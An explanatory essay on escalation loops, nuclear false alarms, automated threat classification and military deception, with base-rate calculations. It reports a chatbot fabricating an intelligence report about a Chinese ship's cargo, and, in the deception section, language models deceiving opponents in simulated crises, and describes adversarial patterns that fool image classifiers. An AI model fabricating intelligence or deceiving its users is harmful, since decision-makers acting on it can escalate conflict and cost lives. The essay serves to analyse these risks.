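# How Machine Error, Deception and Hasty Threat Classification Can Escalate a Crisis Before People Intervene

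## What an escalation loop is

An escalation loop is a cycle in which each side takes the other's reaction to an alarm as evidence of a threat and reacts in turn. Suppose country A's radar software mistakes a flock of migrating geese for a formation of low-flying drones. A's commanders think they have only minutes, so they scramble fighters and move missile launchers out of their shelters. Country B's satellite image software counts dispersed launchers as a sign of preparation for attack, since an army about to attack would disperse them. B puts its air defences on alert and orders its ships to sea. A's analysts, now looking for an attack, see the ships leaving port and take this as confirmation that the drones were real.

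Only the first report in that chain is a mistake about the physical world. B's software is right that A's launchers have moved, and A's analysts are right about the ships, but both sides are wrong about the reasons for these movements. By the time someone realizes that the drones were geese, each side has real military movements by the other to worry about, and an innocent explanation may not help much. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, made this point about a Soviet false alarm of 1983. Moscow could have called Washington on the hotline, but it would have learned almost nothing from a denial, because American leaders who really had launched missiles would have denied it too.

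A threat classification is a judgement, by a machine or a person, about whether an event is hostile. A false alarm is a harmless event classified as an attack, as with the geese, and a missed attack is a real attack classified as harmless. If the sensors stay the same, tuning a warning system to reduce one kind of error generally increases the other.

### Escalation that nobody chose

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, from warnings and alerts up to nuclear use. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at the research institute RAND, adds the condition that the rise must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. The two sides may disagree about where the thresholds lie. A may regard moving its launchers as a routine precaution, while B's planners treat the same movement as the last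 sign before war.

The RAND study by Morgan and colleagues distinguished three kinds of escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a combatant raises the stakes to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a signal. It is accidental when operators bomb the wrong target or stray across a border, or when leaders fail to keep their forces disciplined. It is inadvertent when a combatant intentionally does something that it does not consider escalatory but the enemy does. An escalation loop usually combines accidental and inadvertent escalation. The misread radar return is an accident, and the alerts that follow are deliberate acts whose effect on the other side nobody intended or foresaw. Better sensors and training make the first error less likely but do little to stop the responses to it from escalating the crisis. To address that problem, the study recommended that each side learn the other's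 thresholds and make its own clear.

The political scientist Barry Posen developed the concept of inadvertent escalation during the late Cold War. Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, warned that a major conventional war could push leaders toward decisions they "neither intend nor wish to make". Posen (1992), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, developed the argument by examining the military competition between East and West in Europe. He argued that ordinary fighting on land, at sea or in the air could naturally lead to nuclear escalation, even without a mindless accident and even if nobody wanted it. For instance, a navy that hunts submarines to protect its convoys may sink some that carry the enemy's nuclear missiles, and the enemy cannot tell whether that was the aim. The argument does not depend on computers, but *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson,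 2021) uses it to ask how AI, especially in advanced conventional weapons, could change the risk between nuclear-armed adversaries.

An escalation loop is most dangerous when a side cannot reverse its reaction. One example is launch on warning, a policy or option of firing nuclear weapons after sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead lands. According to the National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch under attack" the same way during the Cold War, but former missile officer Bruce Blair recalled that, in practice, "launch under attack" required commanders to wait for confirmation. The appeal of launching on warning is that an enemy cannot destroy missiles that have already left their silos, and an enemy who knows this has less reason to strike.

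Around 1960, the planning board of the US National Security Council pointed out that commanders could recall bombers but not ballistic missiles, and judged it essential to avoid firing the missiles on a false warning. Launch on warning still entered the American war plan as an option in the late 1970s. William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, argued in 1979 for cancelling it because the warning systems were "just not good enough". The Reagan administration then chose to be deliberately ambiguous. The United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but it would leave Soviet planners strongly uncertain about what it would do. Later presidents kept the capability, and statements by Vladimir Putin in 2018 suggest that Russia has a similar posture. Such ambiguity may well deter an attack, but in a crisis it also obliges the other side to plan for the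 worst reading of whatever it sees.

### Where the automation sits

Automation can enter the chain from event to response at three places: sensors and early warning, analysis and advice, and weapons that can fire without a new human decision. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2019) divided its discussion of machine learning in nuclear forces similarly, into early warning and intelligence, command and control, and weapons delivery. Much confusion about "AI in war" comes from treating evidence about one of these places as evidence about another.

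In early warning, machines detect an event and are often the first to classify it. On 9 November 1979 the North American air defence command received a mistaken warning of strategic attack, and in 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. These nuclear false alarms are good evidence that warning systems fail, but not evidence about machines that fire weapons, because people still decided whether to respond with force.

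A decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. The American Security Project's *Hyperwar* gives the example of Project Maven, a US programme that used deep learning to analyse drone footage and passed possible targets to human decision-makers. A later system of the same name was part of the American targeting process in the 2026 war with Iran. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms and near misses, has an entry on a strike in that war that reportedly killed at least 150 civilians at a primary school in Minab, possibly because the target data were out of date. It is unclear how much the software contributed. This middle category also includes the near miss over a Chinese ship in the same year and experiments on whether people overrule a machine's advice. War games and simulations are mainly relevant here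 too, because they study the choices of people, or of models standing in for them, more than the behaviour of deployed weapons.

The clearest example of a weapon that can fire without a fresh human decision is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships. In its autonomous mode it finds incoming targets by radar, assesses the threat and shoots. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) notes that many drones and other weapons already have fully automated engagement modes. How much control a person keeps varies, and Scharre sorts the possibilities by what the machine does when nobody intervenes:

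- With a human *in* the loop, it stops after each task and waits for approval.
- With a human *on* the loop, it carries on unless a supervisor halts it.
- With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can observe and correct it in time.

The "loop" in these phrases is one machine's control loop, whereas an escalation loop runs between two opponents. According to Scharre, the damage a failing weapon can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long the failure lasts before it is corrected. A supervisor who needs ten seconds to understand what has gone wrong is of limited use if the weapon fires several times in five seconds.

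Mistaken shootdowns by air defences are the main evidence about this last place, but that evidence is less clear-cut than it seems. Scharre writes that when American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, humans were in the loop for both engagements he examines. Those people failed to prevent the individual errors but did stop them from multiplying. Crashes in financial markets are evidence of what happens when rivals' automated systems act on one another at high speed. They don't directly concern any of the three places, and they apply to war only as far as the analogy holds.

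### The wish to decide first

Military writers often describe a decision as a cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. Soldiers call this cycle, devised by the American strategist John Boyd, the OODA loop. Observing means taking in data, such as a group of returns on a radar screen. Orienting means interpreting the data using what one already knows about the season, the political situation and the opponent's habits. One then decides and acts, the action changes the situation, and the cycle starts again.

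The argument for speed is that if an opponent acts while a commander is still deciding, the decision no longer fits the situation, and the slower side can fall further behind with every turn. In missile defence, a large salvo can arrive faster than human operators can deal with it. In *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, and John Allen, a retired US Marine general, add that people tire and then make worse decisions, and that a small force can beat a larger one if it gathers at the right point before the enemy can reinforce. Machines that coordinate many sensors and weapons at once would make this much easier.

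Whether speed was Boyd's main point is disputed. Critics have called the cycle too simple, too focused on speed, and of little use outside air combat, for example in managing a nuclear crisis. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, defends Boyd, arguing that the popular version leaves out orientation, which mattered most to him. In Boyd's fuller scheme, orientation shapes what people notice as well as what they decide and do. Johnson concludes that machines cannot orient reliably in novel and ambiguous situations, and that automation therefore makes human judgement more important. Such general claims about machines become outdated quickly, but the practical difficulty does not depend on this one. People use background knowledge to orient themselves, such as the fact that geese migrate in October, but orientation is also the slowest step and so the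 obvious one to shorten.

Boyd's cycle describes one side. An escalation loop forms when two such cycles join, so that each side's action is what the other observes next. Each side can have a good reason to speed up its own cycle, but when both do, they also speed up the loop between them, which neither controls. According to the RAND study, any technology that lets a force fight with more speed, range and lethality will also let it cross thresholds faster.

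### From mutual alarm to "flash war"

Cold War strategists, including Thomas Schelling, worried that each side's fear of a surprise attack would increase the other's. In their accounts, as in Posen's, people did most of the interpretation and made all the decisions. Two newer terms extend the argument to machines.

"Hyperwar" in its present sense dates from 2017, when Allen and Husain published "On Hyperwar" in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (C4ISRNET, 2017) introduced the term to the defence trade. Allen and Husain defined it as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that responses become nearly instantaneous. By their account, people had already used the word in the Second World War for a conflict with many theatres at once. They wrote largely about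 what a military could gain, though *AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021) paired the prediction with a call for safer and more explainable systems. Hyperwar is mainly an idea about how fast one side can act, and it leaves open what two such militaries would do to each other.

A "flash war" is a conflict that interacting automated systems start or widen faster than people can stop it. Scharre popularised the term by analogy with "flash crashes", sudden collapses in share prices in which trading algorithms have played a part, most famously in 2010. The 2016 paper already made the comparison and gave its most important limit, which is that regulators can pause trading on a stock exchange, but in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". Scharre's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), published in Foreign Policy, brought the argument to a wider readership. It also covered speculation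 by Chinese military academics about a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decision-making.

Other writers soon used the term more broadly. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), opened an article with a fictional flash war in which US and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. *Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, describes how that might happen. Automated systems can react to one another directly, but a commander with minutes to respond to a machine's report of tanks crossing a border may also adopt the machine's judgement. Under this broader definition, a government could enter an escalation loop even with a person in charge of every weapon.

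### Whether a complete loop has ever run

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a complete escalation loop between two sides' automated military systems. The flash wars in the literature are scenarios, analogies or open questions. Whether we could have "something like a flash war" was still a question in an interview with 80,000 Hours in December 2025, almost ten years after Scharre's paper.

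The incident of spring 2026 shows about half of an escalation loop. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had reportedly used an AI chatbot to produce the report, and the military began planning to intercept the ship. The military was therefore reacting to an error in analysis and advice. There is no public sign that Chinese forces or software noticed the preparations and reacted in turn, which would be needed to complete the loop.

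The lack of a known case involving both sides is perhaps somewhat reassuring. Automated warning systems have watched opposing nuclear forces since the 1960s, and none of their false alarms has led to a nuclear exchange. But even if a small loop had occurred, it would be hard to recognise. Each side sees the other's alert but not the software output that prompted it, so somebody would have to compare the classified records of two rivals to reconstruct the chain. The 2026 case involved only one military, and the public still learned of it only months later, through unnamed sources.

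Neither side can determine by testing how its autonomous systems will interact with its opponent's. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* argues that nobody could ever train for, test or truly foresee this rapid interaction. "Never" may be too strong, since a military can build imitations of its opponent's software. But it will not have the real software to practise against, and the behaviour that matters most may depend on details that the imitation gets wrong.

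## How automated systems mistake harmless events for attacks

An escalation loop usually starts with a false alarm, which can have several causes. A part may fail, test data may leak into a live display, or something harmless may look like a missile. A system may also encounter conditions its designers didn't plan for or rely on an outdated record, and a language model may make a claim that no evidence supports. A check that catches one of these errors may miss another.

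### Broken parts and stray test data

The best-documented cases come from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed a mass Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles on the way according to the National Security Archive. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter, in a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that a test scenario had got into the live warning display. The operators could not immediately tell that it was a test, so they began the procedures for a real attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard.

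Officers determined that the warning was false by checking the sensors directly. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none of them, and the satellites had registered no launches. Brown wrote that staff noticed contradictions within a minute and judged the warning spurious in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that eight minutes passed between the first test data and NORAD's assessment that there was no attack.

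Nobody established exactly what happened, although newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the head of the Air Force that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Brown had assured Carter that the failure could not happen again because a new rule forbade connecting the test computer without advance warning. Yet the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data entered the system as real twice the following March. On 5 March a radar's computer treated a simulated target as real, and on 6 March an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. This time the staff knew that tests were under way and recognised both errors at once, and no forces reacted.

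A failed 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the count quickly reached 200 and later 2,020, and the Pentagon's screens at one point showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed. In less than two minutes, Strategic Air Command had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

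NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false numbers. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) found in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that NORAD could not tell what it was sending to the other command posts. Staff there still recognised the error quickly, because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not fit any plausible attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people had recognised the false indication within two or three minutes.

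The military response lasted much longer than the doubt about whether an attack was under way. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, largely to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling the conference also set off standard precautions, and Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had already confirmed that there was no attack. The bomber crews stood down 33 minutes after the first false number. On 6 June, NORAD succeeded in reproducing the fault. A software patch meant to catch a repeat did not catch it immediately, and the crews started their engines again.

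These were real aircraft movements that an opponent could have noticed. Days after the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger", although he may have learned of it only from the American press. In 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet duty officers might respond to an American alert and start a chain reaction. The National Security Archive quotes an unnamed US defence official who offered no assurance and only hoped that Soviet safeguards were equally good.

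### Sunlight, the Moon and a research rocket

Warning satellites look for the heat of a rocket motor and compare it with the heat signatures of earlier launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can give off similar signatures, and radar can also pick up harmless objects that resemble missiles. In 1960 a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, which the system reported as a missile attack. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and the system interpreted it as a missile launched from a submarine off the coast. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel Odom at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

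The most famous case of a natural event mistaken for an attack occurred shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet satellite system indicated the launch of one American missile, then four more. A satellite's infrared sensors had picked up sunlight reflected off high clouds. RFE/RL reported that a program designed to filter out such reflections had failed to do so. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes that night's alignment of the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields as rare, and perhaps the first since the system had become operational. If it was the first, the flaw could not have shown up in earlier service.

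An alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided in less than five minutes that it was false. His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that the United States would have started a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. He had no proof until 23 minutes later. In Hackaday's *The False Alarm That Nearly Sparked Nuclear War* (2021), he recalls realising then that nothing had happened and that he would already have known about a real strike.

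Petrov's reasoning was good for the system he had. A later study, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, concluded that the network could probably detect a massive attack but was unreliable for individual launches. The same reasoning would not have helped NORAD in 1979, because the test scenario looked like the barrage Petrov expected in a real attack.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar, its speed and flight pattern resembled those of a Trident missile from an American submarine. Officers feared that a single warhead would explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars before the main attack. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated the briefcase through which he could authorise a nuclear launch. The procedure allowed ten minutes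 for the whole decision, and radar crews took about eight of them to establish that the rocket was heading out to sea. The sensors were working correctly, and the object was a large rocket. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch in advance, but the ministry never passed the notice to the military.

### Conditions that nobody planned for

A classifier may perform well in the conditions its designers had in mind and badly elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers call this problem distribution shift, meaning the cases a system handles in use differ from those it was trained on. Older systems with hand-written rules have the same weakness.

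On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both men aboard. The system's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, blamed a combination of failures. The criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world rather than the threat Iraq posed. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working, and the battery had poor communications with the units around it. The crew had about a minute to decide, and had trained to react fast and trust the system. The board thought that if they had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified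 the aircraft as its flight path changed.

On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and killed the pilot. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's means of identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, as training exercises had already shown. It also criticised the system's largely automatic operation, which was suited to a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged enemy ballistic missiles only nine times, and did well, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. With so many friendly aircraft passing in front of its radars, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

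### Records that are out of date

On 28 February 2026, the opening day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles fired by American forces hit a school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike was part of an American attack rather than a response to a warning, but it was still an error of threat classification because the targeting process treated a school as a military target. Death tolls differ, but most reports give more than 150, including at least 123 children, and a UN mission put the total at 157.

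The role of outdated data in the Minab school strike is fairly well reported. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, writes that the basic problem was that the site had changed and the military's intelligence record of it was out of date. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg much the same, according to a summary by Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. This kind of error is hard to catch from inside the process because the coordinates can be exact, the missile can work perfectly, and every analyst can agree when they all rely on the same record. To catch it, someone has to check the record against a recent image of the site.

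AI's role in the Minab school strike is disputed. Commentators linked AI to the strike before any findings had emerged. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike showed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) later reported that Pentagon investigators had found that AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike. Erfan's article, in a partisan newsletter, lists overreliance on AI alongside old imagery and staffing cuts, though its headline goes further. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg, the targeting software Maven had recommended the site, and that the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the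 final decision.

Both of those could be true. If Maven drew on the old record, an analyst with the same record might have recommended the same target. The more serious criticism of the software is that commanders relied on it for work that had once taken analysts hours, and in those hours somebody might have noticed that the site had changed. As of October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and without it outsiders cannot tell how much losing that time for checking mattered.

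### Statements with nothing behind them

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. If its source material does not contain an answer, it may still produce a fluent one with plausible names and quantities. It may also draw a firm conclusion from weak evidence. The false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 reportedly came from a chatbot.

The errors described so far began with something outside the software, such as sunlight or a building, or with a fault that engineers could look for. A statement fabricated by a chatbot may have no such origin. An officer who sees missiles on a screen can telephone the radar station, but sensors usually cannot observe what a ship is carrying, so checking a claim about its cargo means tracing it to a document or a witness, which takes time. The number of possible chatbot errors also has no natural limit, because an office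 can generate as many assessments in a day as anyone requests, whereas a radar can misread only what passes in front of it.

### Why most alarms are false

Even if all these errors were rare, most alarms would be false because real attacks are even rarer. The share of alarms that are false depends on the base rate, which is how common real attacks are among all the events a system examines.

Take some invented numbers. A warning system examines 10,000 harmless events a year and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, which makes 10 false alarms a year. It catches 99% of real attacks, and one attack is likely per century, or 0.01 a year. It therefore raises 0.0099 correct alarms a year on average. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once one has seen the evidence, then divides the correct alarms by all alarms:

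P(attack, given an alarm) = 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 10) ≈ 0.001

About one alarm in a thousand is real, even though the system correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless events and 99% of attacks. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, the system produces one false alarm a year, and the share of alarms that are real rises to 0.0099 / 1.0099, or about one in a hundred. Catching every attack instead of 99% of them would barely change that share.

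A second sensor helps far more, provided that its errors are independent of the first's. If it is equally accurate, both sensors will wrongly flag the same harmless event only 0.01 times a year and both will detect a real attack about 0.0098 times a year, so a double alarm is real about half the time. The American warning system therefore uses satellites to detect the heat of a missile's motor and radars to detect the missile itself, so that one physical effect cannot easily cause a false alarm in both. The benefit disappears if both sets of data pass through a shared component that can corrupt them, as they did at NORAD in 1979 and 1980. Direct lines from some of the sensors to the other command posts helped to expose the errors in those years.

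The base rate also changes with the political situation. Suppose that during a crisis leaders put the chance of an attack in the coming week at 1%. The original system still produces about 0.19 false alarms a week, so an alarm that week has about a 5% chance of being real. That justifies taking it more seriously than the same alarm in quiet times, but about 19 in 20 such alarms would still be false.

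NORAD's official figures show the same imbalance. Its first response to a suspicious signal was a missile display conference, in which duty officers at four command posts compared their data. Senators Hart and Goldwater published conference counts covering 18 months. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, lists one more threat assessment conference than the senators, on 6 June 1980.

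| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 (3 according to GAO) |
| Missile attack conferences, which include the president | 0 | 0 |

The officers therefore evaluated a possible threat to North America about twice a week, 147 times in all, and none was an attack. Most of the 147 were questions that the duty officers quickly answered, so counting them all as false alarms would overstate the system's errors. At most five went further. In one of those, on 15 March 1980, a Soviet submarine force fired four real missiles in training, and one seemed for a time to be on a course that could reach the United States. A false-alarm rate like the one in the invented example can't be calculated from the table, because nobody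 counted the harmless events that the system correctly ignored.

### Whether better analysis would help

Better software could prevent many of these errors, and some of NORAD's repairs after 1980 did jobs that one might now give to an AI system. New programs checked that each outgoing message matched what had come in. NORAD also changed the line-checking messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings. Under most conditions, duty officers at Strategic Air Command now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers, which a machine could do almost instantly. Software could also have matched the Norwegian rocket with the notice that the foreign ministry had received. After Minab, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), US Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. That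 use is sensible even if AI contributed to the original mistake, because an AI system can compare far more target records with recent imagery than a team of analysts can.

For all these improvements, engineers can find thousands of examples of garbled messages and altered buildings, and can measure how often the software gets them right. Harmless missile launches are plentiful too. In the late 1980s the American warning centre received data on up to 600 real launches a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD*. A model could learn a lot from such a record about what a test or a space launch looks like, and probably dismiss many of them faster and more reliably than people do.

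There is no comparable record of nuclear missile attacks, because none has ever happened. This limits testing as well as training. As a standard rule of thumb, if a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.01% of harmless events, engineers would need about 30,000 harmless events without an error, or three years of data in the invented example. To show that it catches 99% of attacks, they would need about 300 real attacks without a miss. Harmless events cannot substitute for these, because a program that always answered "no attack" would classify every harmless event correctly.

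Simulated attacks can partly make up for the lack of real examples, but a model trained on them learns what its designers expect an attack to look like, and an enemy has reason to attack differently. A model can instead be trained only on harmless events and flag whatever does not fit, but it is then likely to flag an unfamiliar research rocket or a rare alignment of sun and cloud. GAO warned in 1981 that no system could cover every exception. A summary of its later testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, reports that NORAD had addressed the known problems but that false events continued.

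In June 1980, Brown raised with Carter the worry that people who had seen too many false alarms might ignore a real attack. Having fewer false alarms would ease that worry, but it would also make each remaining alarm more convincing. In the invented example, the improved system raises one false alarm a year, so an officer on a three-year posting might see only three. Each would look like the rare event the officer had trained for, even though about 99 in 100 alarms would still be false.

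## How deception feeds the errors

Unlike the unintended false alarms at NORAD and in the Soviet warning centre, deception is a deliberate effort by an adversary or third party to mislead a system or its users. It is more dangerous than random error because the deceiver chooses when and where to act. A second sensor guards well against random errors, but a deceiver can try to fool both sensors at once, and can wait until the other side already fears an attack.

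### Ways to cause a wrong classification

Some deceivers try to make something harmless look hostile so that the defender wastes ammunition or reveals its radar positions. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, Pakistan appears to have sent waves of drones into India on two successive nights. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) cites Indian press reports that most of the drones were crude, and suggests that they may have served to clutter radar screens and probe air defences. India said that at least one drone was armed, so its gunners could not safely ignore the rest.

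Attackers and smugglers more often want to hide something hostile or forbidden, or make it look harmless. On 21 April 2026, during the Iran war, the maritime intelligence company Windward identified 296 vessels off the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. Only 74 of them were broadcasting their positions. According to Fortune's *The Strait of Hormuz is a data problem, not just a military one* (2026), some tankers in the area broadcast the identity numbers of ships that had been scrapped years earlier.

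A deceiver can also act in advance by corrupting the data a system learns from. Machine-learning software infers what is normal from past examples, so someone who alters those examples, or stages events for the other side to record, can shift the software's later judgements. Egypt used a similar method against Israeli intelligence analysts in 1973. It held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal, then presented its preparations for the October attack as another exercise, and the analysts largely accepted this. A model trained to dismiss an opponent's routine movements could make the same mistake if the opponent made its preparations for war look routine.

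Discovering such tampering can be dangerous too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that leaders who find that an opponent has compromised one of their AI systems may doubt whether their other critical capabilities still work. If they already think war is close, they may escalate deliberately while they still can.

Finally, a third party can use any of these methods to provoke two others. Neither of the two is behind the deception, so neither can stop it, and each would naturally suspect the other. The deceiver could also be an AI system, since language models playing national leaders in simulated crises have deceived their opponents.

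### Fooling an image classifier

Image classifiers can make mistakes that people find bizarre. In 2017, Anish Athalye and colleagues at MIT printed a plastic turtle with a surface pattern that led a standard classifier to label it a rifle from most angles, though it still looked like a turtle to a person. In an experiment closer to military surveillance, Andrew Du and colleagues (2022) placed printed patterns on or near parked cars and photographed the cars from above. The patterns made an object detector much less likely to find the cars.

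These experiments show that the weakness also affects the classification of real objects under real light. It is less certain how well such patterns would work in war. Researchers usually design a pattern with access to the classifier they want to fool, or to a similar one. An army would have to guess what software its opponent uses, and the pattern would have to work at a greater distance, in changing weather, and perhaps against radar and infrared sensors. But patterns designed for one model often fool others to some degree, and an opponent may steal or capture the real software. Militaries seldom publish tests of the classifiers they use, so outsiders have no reliable failure rate for them. Older tricks, such as dummy vehicles and camouflage nets, require no knowledge of the software.

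### Why reassurance loses value

The possibility of deception also does damage, even when nobody is deceiving anyone. Leaders who know that an opponent could fake a peaceful appearance can infer less from one.

Suppose leaders put the chance of an attack at 10%. They then see something reassuring, such as satellite pictures of the other side's bombers parked in their usual places. In peace they would see this 90% of the time, and before an attack only 10% of the time. Bayes' rule gives:

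P(attack, given the signal) = (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.01 / 0.82 ≈ 1%

The pictures have cut the chance of an attack from one in ten to about one in eighty. Now suppose that an attacker could use dummy aircraft or doctored images to produce the same pictures before 80% of attacks:

P(attack, given the signal) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.89 ≈ 9%

The same pictures now lower the chance of attack only from 10% to 9%. This is true even if the bombers are real and the opponent has never built a dummy, because the leaders believe it could have. Even a modest ability to deceive matters. If an attacker could produce the signal 30% of the time, the chance of attack would be 3.6%, about three times what it was with an honest signal.

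Easy faking also makes the absence of the signal less alarming. If the leaders looked for the parked bombers and did not find them, the chance of attack would rise to 50% in the honest case but only to about 18% when faking is easy, since a competent attacker would probably have faked them. On average, this balances the loss of reassurance when the bombers are found. But when a crisis begins with a false alarm, no attack is coming, and the leaders would find the bombers nine times out of ten. Easy faking prevents the signal from calming people in those cases.

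The possibility of deception weakens reassuring evidence more than alarming evidence. An attacker has good reason to look peaceful, but a peaceful country rarely wants to look ready to attack unless it is bluffing. The hotline call that Moscow might have made in 1983 is the extreme case, because an American denial would have left the estimated odds of an attack almost unchanged.

After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April 2025, India blamed Pakistan. Pakistan denied involvement and offered to take part in an investigation, but India refused. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, reports that Indian officials regarded such offers as ploys, partly because they believed that Pakistan had received evidence after the 2008 attack on Mumbai and failed to act on it. Pakistan took the refusal as a sign that India wanted to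 avoid neutral scrutiny. The offer gave each government another reason to distrust the other, although it might have reassured an observer with no history in the dispute.

Leaders can still trust a signal that would be hard or expensive for an attacker to produce. Taking missiles apart in front of inspectors is more credible than a statement of peaceful intent, which an attacker can easily issue, because an attacker couldn't easily take its missiles apart and still attack that week.

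### Warships that were somewhere else

Large ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS) to avoid collisions, and websites show these broadcasts on public maps. On 4 and 5 February 2021, AIS data showed nine Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres in the Baltic, but the Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. The analyst Bjorn Bergman found a pattern in the fake messages and searched for it in a global database. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* reports that nearly a hundred naval vessels, almost all American or European, had suspicious tracks between August 2020 and July 2021. Bergman confirmed 15 cases by comparing the tracks with satellite images, which showed no ship at the reported positions.

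Some of the false tracks would have been serious provocations if they had been real. Eleven warships from NATO countries and their allies seemed to enter Russian or disputed waters, and two Russian warships seemed to enter the waters of Ukraine and Poland. One track showed the American destroyer *Laboon* passing through the Kerch Strait, which Russia had closed to foreign warships. Bergman told KENW (2021) that a real passage would have been extremely unlikely without a major confrontation. No such confrontation occurred, and there is no public evidence that any navy moved a ship or fired a shot because of the false tracks. Nobody has established who made them.

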